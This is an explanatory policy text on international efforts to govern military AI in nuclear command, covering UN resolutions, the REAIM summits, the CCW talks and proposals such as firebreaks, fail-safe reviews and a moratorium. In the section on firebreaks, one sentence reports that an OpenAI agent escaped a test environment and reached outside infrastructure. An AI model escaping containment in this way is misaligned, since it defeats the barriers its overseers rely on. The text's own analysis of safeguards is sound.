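A government's rules for its own forces do not bind its rivals, so states have also tried to agree on common rules for military AI. Since 2023 they have produced several declarations and resolutions but no treaty. The most direct text on nuclear command is a UN General Assembly resolution passed in December 2025. No nuclear-armed state supported it, although seven of the nine have endorsed human control in some form.

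The results depend heavily on how each forum makes decisions. At some meetings, the hosts draft a declaration and each country chooses whether to endorse it. The General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

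### Declarations that states can choose to join

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing states promise to review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems throughout their service lives. They also promise to be able to switch off a system that does something unintended, and to train personnel to resist automation bias. Unlike the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the declaration also covers decision-support software. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China or Russia.

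The February version also called for human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The United States dropped that sentence in November. The shorter text may have been easier to join for the countries the United States hoped to attract, most of which have no nuclear weapons, but it left out the use of AI that affects nuclear stability most directly.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, also let countries opt in:

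| Summit | Outcome | Endorsements | Position of the largest powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A short call to use military AI responsibly | About 60 | The United States and China endorsed it; the organisers did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A more specific blueprint, with a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons | About 60 | The United States endorsed it; China did not |
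| A Coruña, February 2026 | Voluntary principles on responsibility, oversight and testing | 35 of 85 countries present | Neither the United States nor China endorsed it |

An opt-in text can be fairly specific because its drafters don't have to satisfy every objector. The Seoul blueprint restored the sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States had removed from its own declaration. But countries can also easily stop taking part. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts under Joe Biden and declined the third under Donald Trump.

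### The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024. Members affirmed that international law applies to AI in warfare and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

A year later the Assembly adopted a successor resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The main practical result was a three-day informal discussion in Geneva.

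The United States had supported the 2024 text. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quote its explanation for opposing the new resolution, which it said risked "creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control over AI and American troops. It also called any attempt to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". A three-day discussion is far from a governance regime, so the objection makes sense only as a worry about where such discussions might lead. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the objection to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

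The discussion took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure and that participants reached no consensus on a response. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to prepare ideas for the Assembly's autumn session.

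### What resolution 80/23 demands

Mexico brought the narrower subject of nuclear command to the Assembly in October 2025. The resulting resolution, 80/23, is UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). After a preamble that gives its reasons, the Assembly does four things:

1. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons.
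2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control, put it into practice and rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also urges them to tell relevant forums about these measures voluntarily, as far as national security allows.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications or hotlines that make misunderstandings less likely.
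4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding, and it provides for no inspections or penalties.

The first paragraph of 80/23 is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, however, because it covers the whole command system and not only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that let software send a ranked strike list straight to a president, as in the earlier example, would struggle to reconcile that with human oversight of the system. The paragraph also covers older kinds of automation, so it would apply to Russia's Perimeter even if Perimeter uses no AI.

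The second paragraph is narrower, because in diplomatic usage "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore argue that nobody has asked them to publish anything.

### The votes on 80/23

The Assembly's First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, voted on the draft before the full Assembly did. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* gives the results, shown here as votes for, votes against and abstentions:

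| What members voted on | Committee, October 2025 | Assembly, 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| The preamble's paragraph on AI's technical faults | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| The paragraph adding the subject to the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |

Argentina, Burundi, France, Britain, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed the resolution both times, and the Central African Republic joined them in the Assembly. Twenty-two of the 193 members did not take part in the final vote.

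Members did not vote separately on the first paragraph, which demands human control, so no state has voted specifically against that demand. But eight states voted against discussing the subject again the following year.

The paragraph on technical faults won less support than the resolution as a whole. In it, the Assembly warns that malfunctions, intrusions and biases could produce misleading outputs and so lead to accidental nuclear use. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. According to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate complained that the paragraph mixed the general risks of computers with those of AI and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first complaint is fair, since intruders threaten any networked system. The second is weaker, because the paragraph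 refers to flawed "understandings" as well as outputs, and these could be the understandings of a person misled by the software.

The nuclear-armed states' votes on three resolutions that day help distinguish their objections. "Yes or absent" means a state neither voted against the text nor abstained.

| State | Nuclear command (80/23) | Military AI (80/58) | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
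| United States | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| North Korea | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| France | No | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| China | Abstained | Yes or absent | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes or absent |

Britain and France opposed only the nuclear text, so they do not seem to object to UN resolutions on military AI in general, while the United States objects more broadly.

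### The reasons states gave

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three governments repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to nuclear decisions.

RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, summarises several other explanations. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, although it abstained. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

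India also explained its abstention. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, offers its own analysis, not an official reason for the vote. It sees little sign that New Delhi will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders control it so tightly. But it argues that India can't risk "doctrinal rigidity" while China and Pakistan develop their own forces.

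Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes. Israel does not acknowledge its nuclear arsenal, and North Korea threatens an automatic nuclear strike. These positions may have kept them from pledging human control and could also explain their votes.

### Why states oppose a principle they accept

The Western complaint that the resolution says too little about AI's benefits is partly accurate. The preamble mentions that AI could help with disarmament and verification, but not that it could reduce false alarms. But that omission alone does not explain a vote against the resolution. Switzerland voted yes even though it also wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan, which wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, abstained.

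A stronger reason is that the resolution asks for more than these governments have promised. Britain, France and the United States have pledged human involvement in "critical" actions, which lets them decide what is critical. The Assembly wants human control and oversight of the whole system, and wants governments to explain how they provide it. A state that voted yes would find it harder to refuse to answer later questions about its early-warning software.

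The forum also matters because countries without nuclear weapons hold most of the votes in the Assembly and, once the subject is on the agenda, can propose more demanding language every year. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. Russia's insistence that these states talk among themselves first fits this explanation.

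States also have a legal reason to vote no. Widespread support for a resolution can be evidence that states accept a rule as customary international law, which binds countries that never signed a treaty. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that earlier Assembly resolutions fell short of such evidence, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The 9 votes against resolution 80/23 and the 44 abstentions make it harder to argue that the resolution reflects existing law.

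The resolution's sponsorship probably did not help it win support from nuclear-weapon states. United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as presenting the draft with Mexico. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which France, Britain and the United States reject. Mexico softened the text to win those three over. Egypt, which voted for the resolution, regretted these concessions and complained that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

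The Seoul summit is evidence that wording and forum matter more here than the principle of human control. Britain, France and the United States endorsed that principle there in September 2024, in a text that used their own wording and gave nobody a reason to ask for annual reports. The American change is harder to interpret because a new administration had taken office, but Britain and France moved from support to opposition without any public change in their nuclear policy.

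A vote against Resolution 80/23 therefore does not show that a government plans to automate its nuclear weapons, but it does leave rivals to work out which objections are procedural. That is fairly easy with the Western states, which explained their votes. North Korea gave no explanation, which leaves open the possibility that it has such plans. The Assembly was due to return to the subject in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether members have agreed on a successor to the resolution.

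### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention sets general terms, and each of its five protocols restricts a particular kind of weapon, so supporters of binding rules want a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news site, reported that by the middle of the November 2026 review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

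Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

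The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate then shrank:

1. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and to replace "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".
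3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the offer was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. Russia also argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The US preference is hard to reconcile with its votes against all three non-binding resolutions in New York, unless it wants voluntary norms written without the UN.

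Under the final mandate, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. The parties will wait until that work is done to decide whether the instrument should be legally binding, and any party will be able to block that decision too. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls this a softened agreement to extend discussions. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called it a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

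Løvold, who supports a treaty, considers the outcome a defeat. That is mostly right, but Switzerland's view has some merit. The experts' previous task was to prepare "elements" of an instrument, and they now have to write the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" is also less of an obstacle than it looks. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. Losing the word "protocol" in Geneva did more damage, because it would have settled the instrument's legal form.

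Even a strong protocol would not have addressed most nuclear risks. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so a protocol under it would not cover software in a nuclear command post. The protocol might limit drones that attack radars, but the debate in Geneva was about the law of armed conflict, which rarely protects an enemy's early-warning radar.

### The nuclear treaties and the Trump–Xi talks

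The NPT review conference, which works by consensus, is the obvious place for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to make a joint promise to other states. The May 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, so its members have no common text on AI. They have only the separate national reports discussed above, which did not need anyone's approval.

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for human control of nuclear weapons at their first review conference, held in New York in December 2026. The treaty had 74 parties in October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons. The call keeps pressure on nuclear-armed countries but does not oblige them to act. It could also strengthen the suspicion in Washington, London and Paris that demands for human control are an indirect way to pursue disarmament.

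The United States and China can avoid these disputes by talking directly. Trump and Xi Jinping's 2026 meetings produced plans for an AI dialogue, and Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI.

These results are less useful to other diplomats than the single sentence Biden and Xi agreed in 2024. That sentence appeared in both governments' summaries, so the Assembly could quote it in the preamble to resolution 80/23 and urge other states to make similar declarations. Bessent's remarks are one official's account of a conversation, and China could easily dispute any wording others took from them.

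### What each kind of forum can deliver

Consensus is unlikely in a large group even if each member has only a small chance of objecting. If each of the CCW's 128 parties had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a text, the chance that none would reject it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. At 3% each, it would be about 2%. Real objections are neither random nor independent, and negotiators can rewrite a text to remove them, as they did in Geneva by cutting most of its content.

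| Forum | What it takes to adopt a text | Most relevant result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration and REAIM | Each state decides for itself | Detailed voluntary measures and, in Seoul, human control of nuclear weapons | States that object stay away, and supporters can leave |
| General Assembly | A majority of the votes cast | 80/23, which covers whole nuclear command systems | No nuclear-armed state voted for it |
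| CCW | No member objects | An instrument for experts to write by 2028 | One state can remove anything specific |
| NPT review conference | No member objects | No agreed document in 2026 | A dispute on any subject can sink the whole text |
| United States and China | Both governments agree | The Biden–Xi sentence of 2024 | It covers two countries and only the decision itself |

Consensus is still attractive because a rule on nuclear command needs the support of the countries that have nuclear weapons. If Russia accepts a CCW protocol in 2028, it will matter more than a stronger one that Russia ignores. But a state can use the talks to delay a rule it never intends to accept.

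When talks under the CCW have failed to produce bans before, frustrated majorities of governments have negotiated treaties outside the CCW, against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Such treaties can also lose members when a threat grows. Bjertén and Varella report that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had begun to leave the mine treaty by late 2025, citing their defence needs and Russia's war in Ukraine.

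States can also use a majority vote to adopt a text that a few of them have blocked. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. China joined the treaty seven years later. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

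That approach could work for autonomous weapons, where a treaty among willing states would at least restrain those states and perhaps the companies that supply them. It would do much less for nuclear command, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A short statement that several of them accepted would change more than a detailed treaty that none of them joined, and the Biden–Xi statement suggests that such an agreement is easier to reach in a private meeting than in a vote.

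## What rules have been proposed for AI and nuclear weapons?

Proposed rules for AI and nuclear weapons range from a promise that most nuclear-armed states have already made to a freeze on adding some kinds of software to NC3. A single government could adopt some of them immediately, while others would need a treaty.

Two documents from 2026 contain several of these proposals. In July, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the papal summer residence near Rome (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). They issued the Rome Declaration, published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made separate proposals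 to their governments in *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly endorsed them (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

### A pledge by all nine states

Su and colleagues want all nuclear-armed states to confirm explicitly that humans, not software, will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine have already endorsed the idea in different words, so a joint pledge would mainly give them a common text and add Israel and North Korea. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, suggests that the United States and China first reaffirm their 2024 statement. China could then approach Pakistan, and the United States could approach India and possibly Israel and North Korea.

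Sceptics reply that the pledge would forbid something no leader wants to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up such power. The sceptics are probably right, but that is also a reason to expect states to sign, and the pledge would still rule out threats of automatic retaliation.

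Su and colleagues report that officials from some governments without nuclear weapons privately had the opposite worry, that a promise of human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also report that such doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration. Careful drafting can reduce this problem. Resolution 80/23, for example, demands human control until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, which makes clear that control is not the final aim.

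### Agreed definitions

In the Brookings article, Jiang proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warns that without one, two governments could use the same words to justify very different levels of autonomy.

In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin proposes that leaders must, at a minimum, know which assessments AI produced, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. The president in the earlier example, who had two minutes to choose from a ranked list, would probably fail to meet this standard. Any leader who planned to launch on warning of a missile 15 minutes away might also fail to meet it, which is why some governments would resist it.

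Russia refuses to put "meaningful human control" into agreements, and talks about the phrase could last years. But governments can learn from comparing their definitions even if they never agree on one. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI since 2019, in which American and Chinese experts wrote parallel lists of terms. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, is meant to help each side understand what the other means. For instance, a negotiator who knew that Chinese experts use "NC3" mainly for software would mention radars separately.

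### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of whether a country's nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews periodically and to include AI in them. The Rome Declaration contains a similar demand. The United States conducted a review in 2022, before most of the current interest in AI arose.

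NTI argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes tests that could replace these assumptions:

1. Measure how often a model invents false information, using data like the data it would handle in service.
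2. Watch operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they still check its output.
3. Have a team attack the model, for example by corrupting its data, and record how both the model and its operators respond.

American NC3 has more than 200 components, so reviewers would also need to trace which ones pass information to which others.

A government that reviews itself in secret can ignore what it finds, and its rivals learn nothing. NTI adds that most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand AI, so a review team could lack the skills it needs. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, therefore proposes independent audits and a requirement that armed forces report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Even a secret review has value, because a government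 has its own reasons to fear an accident and can fix a fault without telling anyone. Such a review also needs no agreement from a rival, which makes it the most practical of these proposals in the near term.

### A limit on the chance of an accident

Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year and letting each state choose how to meet that limit. They borrow the idea from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decided by 1986 that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. A state that exceeded the launch limit would have to remove AI from the riskiest tasks or strengthen its safeguards, even if it already had a human in the loop.

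In the earlier example, a strike list based on false data had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of reaching the president. If the president approved every such list, the risk of an accidental launch would be a thousand times the proposed limit. Nine states that each ran this risk would together have about a 9% chance of at least one accidental launch in a century. At the proposed limit, the chance would be about 1 in 11,000.

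Nobody can measure a risk that small directly. It would take 30 million years without an accident to be 95% confident that a system met the limit, by the rule of thumb used for false alarms. Engineers would have to estimate how often each safeguard fails and multiply the results, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the officers in the example trust the backup system so completely that they miss every error it misses, the chance of a false list rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, although each safeguard looks as good as before when tested alone.

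Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Another defence is that rough estimates can identify the safer of two designs even when both estimates are badly wrong. That makes the method more useful in a fail-safe review than as a treaty limit, where each government could choose favourable assumptions.

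### Notification and incident channels

Some dangerous incidents would begin without anyone intending an attack. Jiang imagines one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious network activity. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone knows what happened. He proposes a military hotline on which a government could report that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. For European conventional forces, Gryazin suggests advance notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. His model is the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War under which states exchange military information.

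The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 are a first step. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls these confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI and include no way to enforce or verify compliance.

A hotline only helps if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She explains that Chinese officers cannot respond until their leaders have settled on a position, which may take days. An exchange between automated systems could be over in minutes. A government could also use a hotline to claim that a real attack was an accident.

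Advance notices avoid the first problem because they arrive before the crisis. Governments could also agree on a few standard messages for incidents, which a duty officer may send without asking a superior. A message such as "we did not order this and are investigating" proves nothing, but it gives the other side a reason to wait when waiting carries little risk.

### Firebreaks

The proposals so far leave the design of command systems to each government. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, would regulate part of that design. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls for "firebreaks", barriers that block any step towards nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it. He gives two examples:

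- Algorithms that assist early warning and launch systems should have no physical connection to launch authority. An officer might read a warning on one screen and then have to enter any order on a separate machine, so that neither a software fault nor a hacker in the warning system could send it.
- Armed forces should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new ones during a war.

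The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project to develop more such measures with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, using money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners plan to produce a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises based on American conditions, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. They regard a human in the loop as necessary but not enough to prevent every kind of accident.

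Gryazin supports layered barriers partly because of a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident suggests that a promise about how a model will behave is a poor substitute for a barrier it cannot cross, though Gryazin does not think it shows that a model could break into nuclear command systems.

But a physical gap can't stop an officer from believing a false report. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, argues that the most serious risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe, not from giving it authority over weapons. Kimball's second example partly addresses this by keeping software out of one kind of advice, but it doesn't cover warnings or intelligence summaries. Firebreaks would therefore protect well against an accidental or forged launch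 order, but poorly against a genuine order based on a mistake.

### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms

An uncrewed aircraft or submarine carrying a nuclear weapon could malfunction, lose contact with its commanders or fall into enemy hands. Jiang proposes banning such weapons in three stages. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy them in disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other countries about a worldwide ban, and finally all of these countries would discuss a treaty. In 2024, an article in the American publication War on the Rocks also urged the US government to seek agreements on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles.

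Su and colleagues propose banning *autonomous* nuclear weapon systems. Their ban would still allow a nuclear-armed drone that a pilot steers by radio, which Jiang's rule would prohibit. They would consider extending the ban to conventional systems that can carry nuclear weapons, so that a state could not evade it by relabelling a drone as conventional.

Russia is the main obstacle to a ban, because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could approach a coast beneath any missile defence. A Chinese-American ban would not bind Russia, which would have little reason to join a global one. Su and colleagues favour acting early, since they believe no autonomous nuclear weapon is yet in operation and states find it easier to renounce a weapon they don't have. It may already be late for Poseidon, but Jiang's first stage would work without Russia. A treaty would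 also need to define the banned weapons carefully, because every ballistic missile is uncrewed. It could be limited to vehicles that can patrol or wait before they attack.

### Attacks on command systems

Several proposals would protect NC3 from AI-enabled attack, but they forbid different things. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She fears that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim could not tell an accident from an ordered attack. Jiang's September proposal is similar. In May he suggested that the countries promise not to attack AI systems within each other's NC3 at all, including by corrupting their data. The participants in Rome wanted states to prevent any cyber operation against NC3.

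| Proposal | AI starts a cyberattack on NC3 by itself | A person orders one | Spying without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisson and Jiang, September 2026 | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Unclear |
| Jiang, May 2026 | Forbidden if it targets an AI system | Forbidden if it targets an AI system | Unclear |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |

The broader versions would require the United States to give up an option it values. Jiang describes American "left-of-launch" plans to disable enemy missiles before launch with cyberattacks or electronic warfare. The United States might want to keep that option against North Korea even if it gave it up against China. A wide ban would also protect networks that an enemy uses to fight a conventional war. A ban on cyberattacks would not cover Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones, which Su and colleagues say damaged Russian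 early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was defending itself against invasion, so it would probably not have accepted a limit on such drone strikes.

To address the problem of shared networks, Jiang proposes that both countries discuss how to identify shared nodes and avoid attacking them, though neither would want to reveal to its rival where they are. Sisson's version is the easiest to accept because it takes away no weapons, but for the same reason it does not reduce the danger of a deliberate attack. A full ban makes most sense between two states with arsenals so large that neither could expect to disarm the other, since each would lose little and its own deterrent would become safer.

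### A moratorium on high-risk models

In a report for the European Leadership Network, Saltini recommends that the five nuclear-weapon states quickly stop integrating high-risk AI models into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) until they agree on a full framework for assessing the risks. The halt would cover models whose failures nobody understands well enough to predict, such as a model that confidently invents facts. Meanwhile, official talks on lower-risk models would focus on keeping human control.

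The Rome Declaration demands a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. A treaty would bind its members more firmly than a moratorium, but no government would describe its own project as reckless. Saltini's proposal would be clearer if the five states could agree which models were high-risk. Gryazin expects treaty negotiations to take time and wants governments to start voluntary measures while they negotiate.

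A freeze could also delay improvements. NTI (2025) lists better confidence in warnings and a more resilient deterrent among the opportunities from AI and related technologies. If a new model would reduce false alarms from one in 11 years to one in 114, as in the earlier example, waiting ten years for it would add about 0.8 false alarms on average. But engineers could not know the model was that good without centuries of fault-free operation, so a freeze would sometimes block a model that was worse than the existing one.

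Much useful work could continue during a moratorium. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 people from the two fields, recommends prioritising lower-risk uses such as maintenance and the search for software flaws. Deciding how a moratorium would end is harder. If all five states had to agree to end it, any one of them could prolong it indefinitely, and the others might then withdraw. A fixed, renewable term of perhaps three years would avoid this.

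### Rules on conduct or on technology

Most of these proposals restrict what governments do with AI rather than which AI they may own. Limits on ownership would be hard to impose because the same language model can summarise news or intelligence, and no major power will give such models up. Perry World House also argues that AI's military effects depend more on the organisations that use it than on any particular model. In the strike-list example, the risk depended on how long officers had to check the data.

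A rule that names a technology also leads to disputes over what counts as AI. It would not cover Perimeter if the system uses only older automation, and it could become outdated as software changes. Su and colleagues doubt that states would accept blanket bans on capabilities that promise an advantage. They point instead to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for how crews behave near each other without limiting either fleet. The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities included a commitment not to interfere with command and control networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, which makes it a close precedent for a rule on NC3.

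Perry World House adds that developers of commercial AI publish some of their standards and testing practices. An agreement could require a state to follow them without making it reveal a secret programme.

But states also fear what a rival could do in the future. A navy that promises not to attack missile submarines with drones still owns the drones, and it could change its orders overnight. In Ellsberg's model, the fear of losing an arsenal is enough to lower the threshold for striking first. Limits on equipment are more reassuring when the equipment can be seen and counted, as a nuclear-armed drone might be. Software can't be seen or counted, so a rule on conduct is the better choice for most uses of AI.

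### A sample rule and three tests

The following rule is an illustration, not a text that any government has proposed:

> No party shall allow an AI system in its nuclear command, control and communications to take an action that leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, unless a person has approved that action.

It sounds strict, but three cases show how much depends on the wording.

The first case is a classifier that labels heat signals detected by satellites as missiles or harmless events and sends an alert. If an alert counts as "an action that leads to" nuclear use, the rule requires an officer to approve each one before it goes further. The rule is then too broad, because with a missile 15 minutes away, even a two-minute check would take time that leaders need. If an alert does not count as such an action, the rule is too narrow, because a president could order a launch on a false alarm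 without anyone breaking the rule.

A strike-option generator, which gives the president a ranked list of responses, would easily comply with the rule because the president approves the launch and no one is required to examine the list. A state could also run the generator on a general planning network and argue that it was outside NC3. Banning all software that helps prepare strike options would close both gaps but would go too far, because it would also ban a program that estimates how many civilians live near a target. That estimate might persuade a president not to strike.

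The third case is an uncrewed submarine with conventional torpedoes that follows another country's missile submarine. It has no nuclear weapon and no role in NC3, so the rule would not apply even if it sank part of that country's second-strike force. If the rule covered every AI system that could threaten nuclear forces, it would cover most modern anti-submarine equipment. Su and colleagues mention an Australian, British and American test of algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and none of those navies would accept a rule that forbade it.

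A better rule would have a separate clause for each kind of conduct. These clauses are also illustrations:

| Case | Revised clause | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Warning classifier | Software may send a warning by itself but must have no means of changing the readiness of nuclear forces. Before ordering a launch, a leader must have a second report from a sensor whose data that software did not interpret. | A state with only one kind of sensor could not comply. |
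| Strike-option generator | Officers must tell the leader which options software produced and offer at least one that they prepared without it. | Officers could offer a weak alternative that nobody would choose. |
| Uncrewed submarine | No uncrewed vehicle may attack a submarine unless a person has ordered that particular attack. | The vehicle could still follow the submarine and reveal its position. |

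The clause on submarines is stricter than it looks because radio contact underwater is so limited. A vehicle that found a target could seldom get permission to attack while submerged, so it would usually have to come up to communicate or let the target go. A navy might avoid the clause by placing the vehicle on the seabed and calling it a mine, since some mines already release a torpedo when they detect a submarine. The drafters would therefore have to define "vehicle" or include mines, and including mines would restrict weapons that navies have owned for decades.

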